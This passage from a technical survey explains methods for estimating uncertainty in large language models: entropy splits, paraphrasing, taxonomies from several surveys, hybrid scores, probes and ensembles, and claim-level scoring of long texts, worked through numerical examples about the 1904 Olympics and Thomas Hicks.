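Suppose the model always answers Chicago under the first clarification and always St. Louis under the second. Pooling the answers gives each city a probability of 0.5, so total entropy is −(0.5 × log 0.5 + 0.5 × log 0.5) = 0.69 nats. The entropy within each clarification is 0 because the answer never varies, so all 0.69 nats come from the input. The table compares this with two other invented cases that have the same total.

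| Answers for the original choice | Answers for the final choice | Total | Average within | From the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago 100% | St. Louis 100% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Chicago 80%, St. Louis 20% | Chicago 20%, St. Louis 80% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Chicago 50%, St. Louis 50% | Chicago 50%, St. Louis 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

Semantic entropy computed on the pooled answers would be the same in every row. Only the split shows that clarifying the question would solve the problem in the first row but not help in the last.

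Hou and colleagues tested whether the input part could identify ambiguous questions. On 200 questions from AmbigQA, a set of real search queries marked for ambiguity, it had an AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy. On instructions that the researchers had deliberately made ambiguous, it had an AUROC of 0.813, compared with 0.660. Using clarifications from the datasets' annotations raised its AUROC to 0.898 and 0.967, so the method's main weakness is the quality of the clarifications it writes. Many ambiguities in AmbigQA are subtle. For example, one question asks for the lowest number on the FM dial, which depends on the country.

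If the input part is large, the system can show the user the clarifications and ask which one applies. The split also depends on the quality of the clarifications, which can't be judged from the numbers. If the clarification model overlooks one reading of the question, disagreement caused by that reading stays in the "within" part and looks like missing knowledge.

### Paraphrases that change the question

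The same problem affects methods that test for fragility. If a supposed paraphrase changes the question's meaning, a different answer may be correct, and the change in answer will wrongly lower the confidence estimate. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy fell slightly as they added rewrites, and suggest that some rewrites had destroyed the question's meaning.

One of their examples shows how this can happen without an obvious mistake. The original question asks which part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food, and the correct option is saliva in the mouth. The expanded version mentions "enzyme secretion", but the word "enzymes" appears only in the two wrong options about the stomach and small intestine. The extra context could easily pull a model towards them.

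SPUQ's weights are meant to limit the effect of rewrites that change the question's meaning, but text similarity is a weak safeguard. Changing 1904 to 1908 in "Which city hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics?" leaves a ROUGE-L similarity of 0.86, although the correct answer becomes London. "Where did the 1904 Summer Games take place?" means the same as the original but scores only 0.40. The bad rewrite would get more than twice the weight of the good one. SAC3's explicit check should catch the changed year, but it requires another model call for each rewrite. It can also fail, particularly if the same model writes and checks the paraphrases.

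A stronger model may not write more useful paraphrases. In *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs* (Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler, 2026), Claude 4.5 Haiku did at least as well on three of six benchmarks with its own paraphrases as with those of the larger Sonnet and Opus models. This is compatible with Kamoda and colleagues' findings, because their gains came from using GPT-3 in place of crude word substitution and machine translation.

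The way answers are compared can also make a model seem sensitive to wording. Kozodoi and colleagues cite Hua and colleagues' argument that much of the reported sensitivity disappears when a language model, rather than a rigid string-matching rule, judges the answers. The Gadamer example partly supports this, because the program counted "Erlangen" and "Erlangen, Germany" as different answers. Answer matching doesn't explain cases where the model switches between yes and no.

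### Separating wording from chance

If a model answers St. Louis to one wording of a question and Chicago to another, the difference may come from random sampling rather than the wording. At temperature 1, the model might give both answers to the same prompt. SPUQ takes only one answer per version of the prompt, so it cannot distinguish the two causes. Greedy decoding removes the randomness, but a tiny shift in probabilities can then change the answer.

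Yang and colleagues offer a theory of what rewording measures under greedy decoding. Suppose the model's log-odds for answer A over answer B are m, so its probability for A is 1 / (1 + e^(−m)). Each rewrite shifts the log-odds by a random amount, and the model answers A whenever the result is above 0. If the shifts follow a logistic distribution with a scale of 1, the model answers A in a share 1 / (1 + e^(−m)) of the rewrites, which equals its original probability for A. With a scale of 2, a model whose original probability for A is 0.70 answers A in only about 60% of the rewrites.

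On this theory, rewording a question recovers a number that a white-box method could read directly, and heavier rewording works like a higher temperature.

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, found evidence that rewording a question improves uncertainty estimates beyond what repeated sampling of one wording achieves. They fixed the total number of answers and varied the number of wordings used to get them. The table gives the AUROC for GPT-3.5 when the uncertainty score is the spread of the answers' meanings.

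| Wordings | Answers per wording | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.790 | 0.668 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.849 | 0.696 |
| 1 | 12 | 0.835 | 0.692 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.874 | 0.711 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.864 | 0.720 |

Six answers to six wordings did slightly better than twelve answers to one wording. Semantic entropy also improved on TriviaQA, from 0.801 with one wording to 0.831 with four. Raising the temperature improved AUROC too but, unlike paraphrasing, reduced accuracy. A higher temperature can help a small sample by breaking ties, so the experiment doesn't completely rule out the theory that rewording acts like a higher temperature.

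Rewording the question mainly helped models trained to follow instructions. On TriviaQA, spreading twelve answers over six wordings raised AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, but only from 0.875 to 0.881 for its base model.

Cox and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in answers comes from the question's wording. They turned each answer into coordinates, much as the eccentricity score does, and split the variance into variance within each wording and variance between the wordings' averages. They call the variance between wordings epistemic, while Hou and colleagues call the matching part of their entropy split aleatoric.

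Chance alone produces some variance between wordings, because the average of a few random answers also varies. Cox and colleagues estimate that with n answers per wording, about 1/n of the variance would be between wordings even if the model were insensitive to wording. That share is 50% with two answers per wording. With six, it is 17%, compared with the 26% to 38% measured for the Llama 2 models.

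Those last figures probably exaggerate the effect of wording. To avoid dividing by zero, the formula adds small constants that assign a share of 50% to any question whose answers are all the same. If the reported figures are averages over questions, these questions pull them up towards 50%. The fairest comparison therefore uses two answers per wording, where the constants and the baseline both give 50%. The measured shares there were 53% to 55%, so wording had an effect, but most of the variance between wordings in that setting could have come from chance.

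### Accuracy at a matched number of calls

Kozodoi and colleagues compared different places to introduce variation when a system can generate only a fixed number of answers. They gave Claude 4.5 Haiku 400 questions from each of six benchmarks and took a majority vote among its answers. The table shows the average gain in accuracy over a single answer, and how often the answers disagreed.

| Source of variation | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | Questions with disagreement |
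|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 1.8 | 27.4% |
| Typing errors | 1.2 | 37.8% |
| Repeated sampling | 0.9 | 22.8% |

Every method used the same sampling temperature, so the outputs of the two that changed the input also varied by chance. Paraphrasing needed one extra call to generate the paraphrases. The gain from paraphrasing on a multilingual test was 2.75 points for Haiku but only 0.25 for the larger Opus.

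The study measured accuracy and disagreement but not whether disagreement predicts errors, so it has no AUROC or calibration result. It warns against treating the vote shares as calibrated confidence, because a majority vote can amplify a confident mistake. Typing errors produced the most disagreement but a smaller accuracy gain than paraphrases, which suggests that some of the disagreement came from damage to the question rather than from the model's uncertainty.

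### Errors that survive every rewording

Rewording can expose an error only if some version of the question produces a different answer. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) sorted confident errors by whether any equivalent prompt, instruction or decoding setting led to the correct answer. They call the errors that can be corrected this way semantic illusions and the rest confabulations. This reverses much of the earlier usage, since Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for arbitrary errors that sampling another answer might correct.

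The labels became fairly stable with about ten paraphrases. More paraphrases can only move an error from the uncorrectable group to the correctable one, so some errors may always be labelled uncorrectable only because testing stopped too soon. For the median question in the correctable group, only 17% of 30 paraphrases led Gemma to the correct answer, and 13% led Llama to it. Five paraphrases could easily all fail to correct such an error, although different wrong answers would still indicate uncertainty.

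Song and colleagues' theoretical case for rewording has the same limit built into it. They imagine a true function f* and a model f that approximates it, both with numerical outputs, and make small random changes to the input that leave f* constant. For small changes of variance σ², the result is approximately:

Variance of the model's output / σ² = |∇f|² × sin²θ

Here ∇f is the direction in which the model's output rises fastest, and θ is the angle between that direction and the one in which the true value rises fastest. If the model's output is always 5 too high, the two directions coincide, so θ and the variance are both 0. The model is wrong everywhere, but no harmless change to the input reveals the error. Similarly, paraphrasing the Olympics question would not expose the error if the model outputs Chicago for every version.

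## How the methods have been classified, 2023 to 2026

The four families group methods by how they get a score: reading the token probabilities, asking the model how confident it is, repeating the question or rewording it. Other researchers have grouped the same methods by how much computation they need, the evidence they use or the source of the uncertainty, so different surveys can group the same method with quite different ones.

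### What each scheme sorts by

*Look Before You Leap* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2023) separated single-inference, multiple-inference and perturbation methods in an early scheme based on the number of model runs. The scheme is easy to apply, but it puts perplexity and a stated confidence of "90%" in the same class, since both can come from one run. The perturbation class also covers more than rewording the prompt, because a method can alter the answer while the model is still writing it.

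*A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods by the evidence they use. Its four classes are token-level, self-verbalized, semantic-similarity and mechanistic interpretability methods. Mechanistic interpretability explains a network's behaviour from its internal activity. Few researchers had used it to quantify uncertainty at the time, and the survey includes it mainly as a promising direction. Semantic entropy appears in both the token-level and semantic-similarity classes. Methods that reword the prompt have no class of their own, although the calibration chapter mentions combining the outputs of several prompts.

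Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, classify methods by the source of the uncertainty they address. Input uncertainty comes from vague prompts such as "What is the capital of this country?", reasoning uncertainty from the steps towards an answer, and parameter uncertainty from gaps in training. Prediction uncertainty is variation between sampling runs. They also classify methods by how much computation they need: one generation, several generations, several generations plus an extra model, or fine-tuning.

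The cost scale is useful in practice. Liu and colleagues cite estimates that multi-sample methods cost $12,000 per million queries on trillion-parameter models and improve AUROC by at most 0.02. The 0.02 limit can't hold everywhere, since agreement among samples beat perplexity by 0.20 in Nan and colleagues' test on school math.

Classifying methods by the source of uncertainty is harder, because a method detects only that the answer changed, not why. Liu and colleagues list SPUQ, which rewords the question, as a measure of input uncertainty, and they call input uncertainty aleatoric. Wang and Zhang, however, say that sensitivity to rewording reveals epistemic uncertainty.

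Ou and colleagues trace the sources of uncertainty through the generation process. They write the output as y = f(P(x, θ)), where x is the input, θ the model's parameters, P the token distributions and f the decoding procedure. Randomness can enter through any of these four components. For example, if a model gives the token "St" a probability of 0.70, greedy decoding removes the randomness in f, but P still assigns a probability of 0.30 to other tokens.

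They then sort the methods separately by how each produces an estimate. Bayesian and ensemble methods mostly vary the parameters, consensus-based methods compare several outputs, and single-pass methods need only one generation. Their table lists no source for prompted stated confidence or for P(True), because these scores depend on the model's ability to judge itself. Stated confidence, one of the simplest methods, is therefore hard to classify by source.

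Wang and Zhang cover only black-box methods and use five categories: verbalization-based, sampling-based, explanation-based, multi-agent and hybrid. Their sampling-based category includes both repeating and rewording the question.

Explanation-based methods examine the reasoning as well as the answer. CoTA, for example, samples several chains of reasoning and compares each with the original. Its agreement score is the share of all steps in the two chains that have an equivalent step in the other chain. If two of the original's three steps and both of the sample's two steps have a match, the score is 4 / 5 = 0.80. Two chains could score this well and still name different cities, because both might correctly describe how Chicago was awarded the Games.

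In multi-agent methods, several instances of a model, or several different models, answer a question and debate it. DiverseAgentEntropy gives each agent a different rewrite of the question. Each agent then discusses the question with agents that disagree with it, and may revise its answer. After T rounds, an agent that has revised its answer q times gets a weight proportional to T − q + 1. Suppose that after three rounds, two agents answer St. Louis, one after no revisions and the other after one, and a third answers Chicago after three revisions. The weights are proportional to 4, 3 and 1, so St. Louis gets 7/8 of the total and the entropy is 0.38 nats. With equal weights, it would be 0.64. Wang and Zhang caution that agents with similar biases may add computation without improving the estimate.

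Liang and colleagues describe each method by three properties instead of assigning it to one class:

- What it observes. This can be the updates made by individual parts of the network, the hidden state (the vector of numbers that passes from layer to layer), the token probabilities, or the meanings of the answers.
- What it resamples between runs, which can be nothing, the output, the input or the parameters.
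- What auxiliary structure it uses, such as a trained classifier, a set of paraphrases, or labelled answers for adjusting the score afterwards.

Discrete semantic entropy observes meanings and resamples outputs. It has no auxiliary structure, because the NLI model counts as part of observing meaning. Stated confidence fits the classification less well, because Liang and colleagues define uncertainty as dispersion and a single "90%" has none. They still place stated confidence with the methods that observe meanings.

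The table shows the closest match for each family.

| Scheme | Heuristic score | Verbalized confidence | Output variation | Input manipulation | Classes outside the four families |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Song and colleagues | Single-inference | No separate class | Multiple-inference | Perturbation | None |
| Shorinwa and colleagues | Token-level | Self-verbalized | Semantic-similarity | No separate class | Mechanistic interpretability |
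| Liu and colleagues | Prediction, one generation | No separate class | Prediction, several generations | Input | Reasoning, parameter |
| Ou and colleagues | Single-pass | Single-pass | Consensus-based | Mostly consensus-based | Bayesian, most ensembles |
| Wang and Zhang | Not covered | Verbalization-based | Sampling-based (direct) | Sampling-based (perturbation) | Explanation-based, multi-agent |
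| Liang and colleagues | Observes token probabilities, resamples nothing | Observes meanings, resamples nothing | Usually observes meanings, resamples outputs | Resamples inputs | Observes internal states, or resamples parameters |

Only Liang and colleagues' scheme separates all four families and can also classify methods outside them. However, it is harder to use, and much of its detail concerns internal signals that users of commercial models can't see.

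### Methods that fit more than one family

In P(True), the model judges its own answer, as in verbalized confidence, but the score is a token probability. Shorinwa and colleagues therefore call it token-level. Liang and colleagues agree that it uses token probabilities but call it a surrogate for a judgment about meaning, because the word "True" was chosen for its meaning.

It is best seen as a white-box form of asking the model. It is not a heuristic score in the four-family classification, because it uses the probability of a reply about the answer, not the probabilities of the answer's own tokens. Someone with text-only access could approximate it by asking the true-or-false question many times and counting the replies.

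SPUQ is harder to classify because it can change the prompt's wording and the temperature together, and one version also uses stated confidence. Liang and colleagues list it twice, among methods that compare answers by similarity and among those that use stated confidence. Input manipulation is a reasonable label because rewording distinguishes SPUQ from ordinary repeated sampling.

Sampled verbalized confidence involves prompting a model several times for an answer and a confidence score. Whether this measures disagreement between the samples depends on how they are combined. Wang and Zhang group the answers by meaning, average the stated confidence within each group and choose the group with the highest average. If three samples give St. Louis with an average confidence of 85% and two give Chicago with an average of 95%, this rule returns Chicago at 95%, although most samples gave St. Louis.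 Sampling makes each average more stable, but the size of a group has no direct effect on the result, so this version is still mainly verbalized confidence. Adding up the confidence in each group instead of averaging it would take into account both stated confidence and agreement between samples.

### Hybrids

Hybrid methods combine signals deliberately, in the hope that one will catch errors that another misses. The formulas below follow Wang and Zhang.

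BSDetector compares the answer with sampled answers to get a consistency score, then asks the model whether the answer is correct. "Correct" counts as 1, "Not sure" as 0.5 and "Incorrect" as 0:

Confidence = 0.7 × consistency + 0.3 × self-assessment

If St. Louis has a consistency of 0.60 and the model calls it correct, confidence is 0.42 + 0.30 = 0.72. If every sampled answer is Chicago, only the model's self-assessment can protect against an error. Confidence in Chicago is 1 if the model calls it correct, and still 0.70 if it calls it incorrect.

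SteerConf asks the same question under several prompts that push the model towards more or less confidence. Reliable confidence should change little under this pressure. With μ as the mean stated confidence, σ as its standard deviation and a as the share of prompts that produce the most common answer:

Confidence = μ × 1 / (1 + σ/μ) × a

If three prompts give St. Louis at 60%, St. Louis at 80% and Chicago at 100%, then μ is 0.80, σ is 0.16 and a is 2/3, so the confidence score is 0.80 × 0.83 × 0.67 = 0.44. The score can never exceed the mean stated confidence, which helps against overconfidence. But if the model answers Chicago at 90% under every prompt, the score stays at 0.90. SteerConf also uses the score to choose which prompt's answer to return, so it can change the answer as well as the confidence.

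DiNCo addresses the problem of stated confidences that add up to more than 100%. It asks for several candidates, takes the one with the highest stated confidence, C(y), as the answer, and treats the others as distractors, y′:

Normalized confidence = C(y) / max(1, C(y) + Σ C(y′) × u(y′) × d(y′))

Confidence = ½ × consistency + ½ × normalized confidence

An NLI model supplies both weights. The weight d is the probability that a distractor and the answer contradict each other, averaged over both directions. The weight u is 1 divided by the sum of the probabilities that the distractor entails each distractor in the list, including itself, which keeps different wordings of the same distractor from counting several times.

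Suppose the model gives St. Louis 80%, Chicago 60%, "Chicago, Illinois" 60% and New York 20%. If the NLI model treats the two Chicago answers as equivalent, each gets u = ½, and all other weights are 1. The total is 0.80 + 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 1.60, so the normalized confidence is 0.50. With a consistency of 0.60, the final confidence is 0.55.

UF Calibration, designed for multiple-choice questions, replaces the text of the model's chosen option with "all other options are wrong" and checks whether the model still chooses that option. It calculates the confidence in an option by multiplying this measure of fidelity by 1 minus the uncertainty of the sampled answers.

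Other surveys classify hybrid methods by whichever component fits their scheme. Ou and colleagues count BSDetector as consensus-based, while Liang and colleagues group it with stated-confidence methods. The combination rules are also somewhat arbitrary, since there is no general reason to give consistency 70% of the weight in one method and 50% in another. Wang and Zhang warn that a carelessly designed combination may work only on particular tasks.

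### What the four families leave out

Hidden-state probes are the largest omission. To build one, researchers run the model on questions with known answers, record the hidden state at some layer and train a small classifier to predict whether the model's answer is correct. SAPLMA is an early example, and P(IK) is a similar method that predicts whether the model knows the answer. After training, the probe needs only one run of the model and adds very little computation.

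Probes can also be trained on labels other than correctness. Semantic entropy probes, for example, learn to predict semantic entropy from the model's hidden state, which avoids having to sample several answers each time. Like semantic entropy itself, they presumably miss errors that the model repeats across samples.

Some methods use hidden states without labels. INSIDE samples several answers and measures how widely their hidden states spread, much as output-variation methods do with text. In Liang and colleagues' tests, INSIDE performed at chance level on multiple-choice questions, where the samples had nearly identical hidden states.

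Shorinwa and colleagues point out that probes reveal correlations, not causes. A correlation is enough to flag errors when the questions resemble the training data, but it may be much weaker on other questions, as Kadavath and colleagues found when they trained P(IK) only on trivia.

A trained predictor can also be black-box. APRICOT trains a separate model on the question and the generated text alone. It groups similar questions and uses the accuracy in each group as the target confidence, much as Lin, Hilton and Evans did with types of arithmetic problem.

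Ensembles over model parameters keep the question fixed and change the model. Training many complete language models takes too much compute, so most of the recent versions use LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights to a frozen model. LoRA ensembles train several of these sets. Laplace-LoRA trains one set and then estimates a probability distribution around its weights, while BLoB learns the distribution during training.

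Such a distribution can be used to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, at least approximately. The calculation is the entropy split that Hou and colleagues used, with different models in place of clarified questions, and disagreement between models is the epistemic part. Suppose one model gives St. Louis a probability of 0.90 and Chicago 0.10, and another gives the reverse. The total entropy is 0.69 nats, of which 0.37 comes from the models' disagreement.

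Ou and colleagues rate every parameter method that needs training as high in consumption. The adapters in a LoRA ensemble also share one frozen model, so they may well share its errors.

Separately trained models are more likely to make different mistakes. MUSE measures disagreement among several models' probability distributions and combines a subset that disagrees less. Wang and Zhang also describe work by Xue and colleagues, who argue that methods that check one model's samples against each other may be close to their performance limit. They instead compared the answer with a second model's answer and found that even a weaker second model adds useful information. This comparison needs only text, which makes it practical for users of commercial models, but the four families leave it out. Liang and colleagues include it by treating a different model as another draw of the parameters.

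### What internal signals add to sampled answers

Liang and colleagues also tested how much information is lost by looking only at meanings. The updates inside the network add up to the hidden state, the hidden state determines the token probabilities, and those determine how often each meaning appears. Each step discards information, so two questions can produce the same spread of meanings from different hidden states. If the model is right on one and wrong on the other, no formula applied to the spread can distinguish the two.

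They gave three models 3,000 questions from each of TriviaQA, PopQA (factual questions about particular people and things) and MMLU, and collected one greedy answer and 20 samples per question. They then trained probes on labelled answers to predict correctness. The first probes used eight features of the sampled meanings, such as semantic entropy and the size of the largest group, and later ones added internal signals step by step. The table gives AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

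| Signals available to the probe | TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled meanings | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.796 |
| Plus token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.803 |
| Plus hidden state | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.807 |
| Plus attention and layer updates | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.807 |

On TriviaQA the full set of signals raised AUROC by 0.039, of which the hidden state contributed 0.024. Liang and colleagues call the gain real but small. The gain was smaller for the other two models, at 0.017 for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and 0.018 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On PopQA the final step lowered Qwen's AUROC by 0.005 even though the probe had lost no information, so differences of that size mean little.

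This is fairly encouraging for someone who can see only text, since twenty sampled answers contain most of the signal that these probes could find. But the 0.871 comes from a classifier trained on labelled answers, and the study's ready-made scores did no better than the matching probes. The experiment always included the samples, so it does not show how well internal signals would do without them.

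The hidden state helped most, and by more than the average gain, on errors the model made with high confidence. Tan and colleagues found that the gap between semantic entropy and a classifier on internal states was much larger for errors that a model repeats every time. Text-only sampling may therefore perform only slightly worse than methods that use the hidden state on typical questions, but much worse on the most misleading ones.

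Some of that loss might be recoverable without access to the network. The probes' text features did not include stated confidence, and Kumaran and colleagues' experiments on Gemma suggest that a model's confidence rating draws on internal information beyond the token probabilities of its answer. Asking the model for its confidence, or checking with a second model, could therefore add information that more samples of the same answer would not.

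## Scoring individual claims and long texts

A biography can contain dozens of statements, most of them true, and a single score for the whole text does not show which ones to check. Claim-level methods score each factual statement separately. The term "claim-level" covers two tasks, and a method that suits one may not suit the other.

### Supplied claims and generated claims

A model can be given a statement, such as "St. Louis hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics", and asked to judge how likely it is to be true. It can also write a long text, and a system then scores every statement in it.

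Asking the model for its confidence works in both cases, because the statement becomes part of the prompt. Resampling does not work directly on a supplied claim, because it measures how much the model's answers to a prompt vary, and a supplied claim is not an answer to any prompt. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025) could therefore apply sampling methods to arguments that their models had written, but not to the claims under test, which came from existing datasets.

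A system can avoid the problem by turning the claim into a question ("Which city hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics?") and sampling answers. With white-box access, it could also compute the token probabilities of the supplied sentence, but these would mostly measure how predictable someone else's wording is.

A text that the model wrote has a prompt to repeat, but the new samples may cover different topics. If a user asks for a biography of Thomas Hicks, who won the marathon at the 1904 Olympics, one version may mention his birthplace and job while another describes only the race. Farquhar and colleagues found that regenerating one sentence at a time does not help, because the new sentence may be about the person's family one time and their profession the next.

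### Split, score, aggregate

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage procedure that fits most long-text methods. A program splits the response into sentences or claims, scores each one, and combines the scores if the user also wants an overall score.

Ordinary software can split a text into sentences, but extracting claims takes a language model. The responses in the experiments contained about 25 claims each, or roughly five per sentence. One false claim makes a whole sentence wrong, so 72% of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies were correct but only 46% of the sentences were.

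Splitting responses into claims seems reliable. Two of the researchers checked 410 extracted claims and found that one misstated the response and that the model had missed three other claims. Another 13 extracted claims made sense only in context, for example because they began with "he".

For the last stage, a plain average of the claim scores worked best overall. Using the lowest claim score instead reduced the correlation with factual accuracy by 0.10 to 0.17, because one doubtful claim is weak evidence about the other 24. A hospital might still prefer the lowest score if a single false statement could do serious harm.

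Most of these studies mark the claims with FActScore, a procedure in which a language model compares each claim with the relevant Wikipedia article. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, had people check 100 claims and found that the automatic marks were right for 77%.

### Claim-conditioned probability

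Fadeeva and colleagues score claims from token probabilities, which need no extra samples. They separate three reasons why a model may be unsure of its next word:

- It may be undecided about what to mention next, such as a birthplace or a birth date.
- It may be undecided between wordings, such as "art" and "painting".
- It may be undecided about the fact itself.

A model's uncertainty about the next word can concern the fact, its wording, or which subject to address. Only uncertainty about the fact is a reason to distrust the claim, so claim-conditioned probability (CCP) tries to remove the other two kinds. For each word, it substitutes each of the ten most probable alternatives and uses a natural language inference (NLI) model to compare the result with the original text. CCP treats an alternative that entails the original as the same claim and one that contradicts it as a rival claim.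 It ignores neutral alternatives because it treats them as changes of subject.

CCP of a word = probability of the same claim / probability of the same claim and its rivals

Suppose a model writes "Hicks was born in America". The table gives invented probabilities for the last word.

| Word | Probability | Relation to "Hicks was born in America" |
|---|---|---|
| America | 0.40 | Same claim |
| 1876 | 0.30 | Neutral, so ignored |
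| England | 0.20 | Contradicts it |
| Massachusetts | 0.10 | Entails it |

The CCP is (0.40 + 0.10) / (0.40 + 0.10 + 0.20) = 0.71, compared with a plain probability of 0.40. Only a third of the model's apparent uncertainty, the 0.20 for England, was about the fact itself. Hicks was born in England. The uncertainty of the whole claim is 1 minus the product of the CCPs of its words, with function words such as "in" given a CCP of 1.

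When claims in English biographies written by four models were labelled automatically, CCP had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.71, higher than perplexity, token entropy, sequence probability and P(True) for every model. On the 100 claims that people checked, CCP reached 0.78, compared with 0.69 for the next-best score. FActScore itself, which has access to Wikipedia, reached 0.72 on those claims, but 100 claims are too few for a gap of 0.06 to be strong evidence that CCP is better.

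### Checking a claim against other samples

LUQ (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses only generated text. Like the NLI variant of SelfCheckGPT, it splits a response into sentences and measures how well other sampled responses support each one. Comparing whole responses works poorly because long texts on the same subject all look similar.

An NLI model takes a complete sample as its premise and one sentence as its hypothesis. LUQ drops the probability of "neutral" and uses the rest:

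Support = P(entails) / [P(entails) + P(contradicts)]

The same formula can score a single claim. The table shows its score for "Hicks was born in America", based on four invented samples, alongside the scores from two simpler measures.

| What the sample says | Entails | Neutral | Contradicts | LUQ support | Entailment only | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hicks was born in Boston | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
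| Hicks was born in England | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Hicks was an American runner | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Hicks won the marathon in 1904 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| Average | | | | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.74 |

Only one sample states that Hicks was born in America, and one contradicts this. LUQ still gives the claim a confidence of 0.64, because dropping the "neutral" class makes two samples that do not mention his birthplace count as fairly strong support. Plain entailment gives 0.30 because it counts those two samples as not supporting the claim.

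The original LUQ averages the support over all sentences and samples for each response, then subtracts the overall average across responses from 1 to get one uncertainty score for the prompt. LUQ-Atomic splits responses into claims instead of sentences. LUQ-Pair compares each sentence with a sample's sentences one at a time and keeps the best match, because NLI models can be less reliable with long premises. Both variants did better than the original.

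The correlation between LUQ's uncertainty and the share of correct facts in biographies by six models ranged from −0.60 for GPT-4 to −0.85 for Gemini 1.0 Pro. For the three open models, it was between −0.72 and −0.78, while the correlation for semantic entropy was weaker, between −0.51 and −0.59. Declining to answer the 15% of prompts with the highest uncertainty raised GPT-3.5's average factual accuracy from 68.3% to 75.0%.

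Zhang and colleagues also collected answers from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the open model Yi-34B and kept the one with the lowest uncertainty for each prompt. The selected answers scored 76.6%, against 72.1% for GPT-4 alone. Some of that gain must come from replacing GPT-4's refusals with other models' answers, because GPT-4 declined about 13% of the prompts and each refusal counted as zero.

### Claims and responses as a network

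*Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) splits every sampled response into claims, including the responses not shown to the user. A language model merges duplicate claims. The method then builds a graph that links each claim to every response that entails it.

A claim's degree is the number of lines from it, which equals the number of responses that support it. Closeness centrality also depends on the rest of the network. In a connected network, it is the number of other claims and responses divided by the sum of the shortest distances from the claim to them.

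Suppose three responses about Hicks contain four different claims:

| Claim | Responses that contain it | Degree | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won the 1904 Olympic marathon | 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Lived in Massachusetts | 1 and 2 | 2 | 0.46 |
| Was born in America | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Trained as a doctor | 3 | 1 | 0.35 |

The last two claims have one supporting response each, so counting supporting responses scores them equally. Closeness ranks the birthplace higher because it appears in a response that shares more claims with the others. This would help if a response that differs from the others on one point is more likely to be wrong on other points. In tests with GPT-3.5, false claims tended to lie farther from other claims.

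On biographies, closeness had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90 across GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for counting. Much of this advantage may come from breaking ties, which are common when a count covers only five responses. Adding the model's stated confidence to the count also breaks ties, and it raised the AUROC of counting to between 0.82 and 0.88.

### Turning claims into questions

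Semantic entropy can score a claim, given a question that it answers. Farquhar and colleagues had a language model write such questions for 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, then sampled several answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. For "Hicks was born in America", the question could be "Where was Thomas Hicks born?" If the answers are Boston, England and Canada, the claim is doubtful. The method doesn't use the original text again, so it would work equally well on a supplied claim.

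Many claims are harder to turn into questions. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor". The question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several right answers, since Ryan is also a comedian, writer and presenter, so varied answers don't indicate an error. The question "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" contains the answer. The full sentence, which lists all of Ryan's professions, is much easier to convert. This may be why Farquhar and colleagues, whose units contained several small claims, got better results than Bouchard and colleagues.

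In *IUQ*, Fan, Duan and Xu (2026) also question the model about its claims. They combine agreement across samples with a measure of how faithful the model stays to its own claims within one sample, and report better results than earlier methods on two long-form datasets.

### Comparing the methods on the same texts

Bouchard and colleagues compared these black-box methods on five models: Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick. The models wrote 500 biographies and answered 400 prompts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains, with ten extra samples for each. The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models, using the best version of each method.

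| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Claim–response entailment | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Graph centrality | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Stated confidence in each claim | 0.59–0.69 | 0.58–0.65 |
| Questions about each claim | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Best sentence-level method | 0.65–0.72 | 0.57–0.67 |

The best claim-level AUROC in each of the ten combinations of model and dataset was between 0.67 and 0.80. No sentence-level score exceeded 0.716. In all ten, claim–response entailment, the "entailment only" column in the Hicks example, was first or within 0.01 of first, and it beat LUQ's formula. One would expect it to beat LUQ if a sample's failure to mention a claim is only weak evidence against that claim.

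The graph methods' lead over simple support almost disappeared here. One likely reason is that Jiang and colleagues counted yes-or-no judgments, whereas Bouchard and colleagues averaged NLI probabilities, which rarely produces tied scores. If closeness helps mainly by breaking ties, it could add little to these averages.

Overall, stated confidence ranked below both but above question-based scoring. That order held for all five models on science and geography. On biographies, the ranking of stated confidence and question-based scoring varied by model. Stated confidence was clearly ahead for GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 but clearly behind for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

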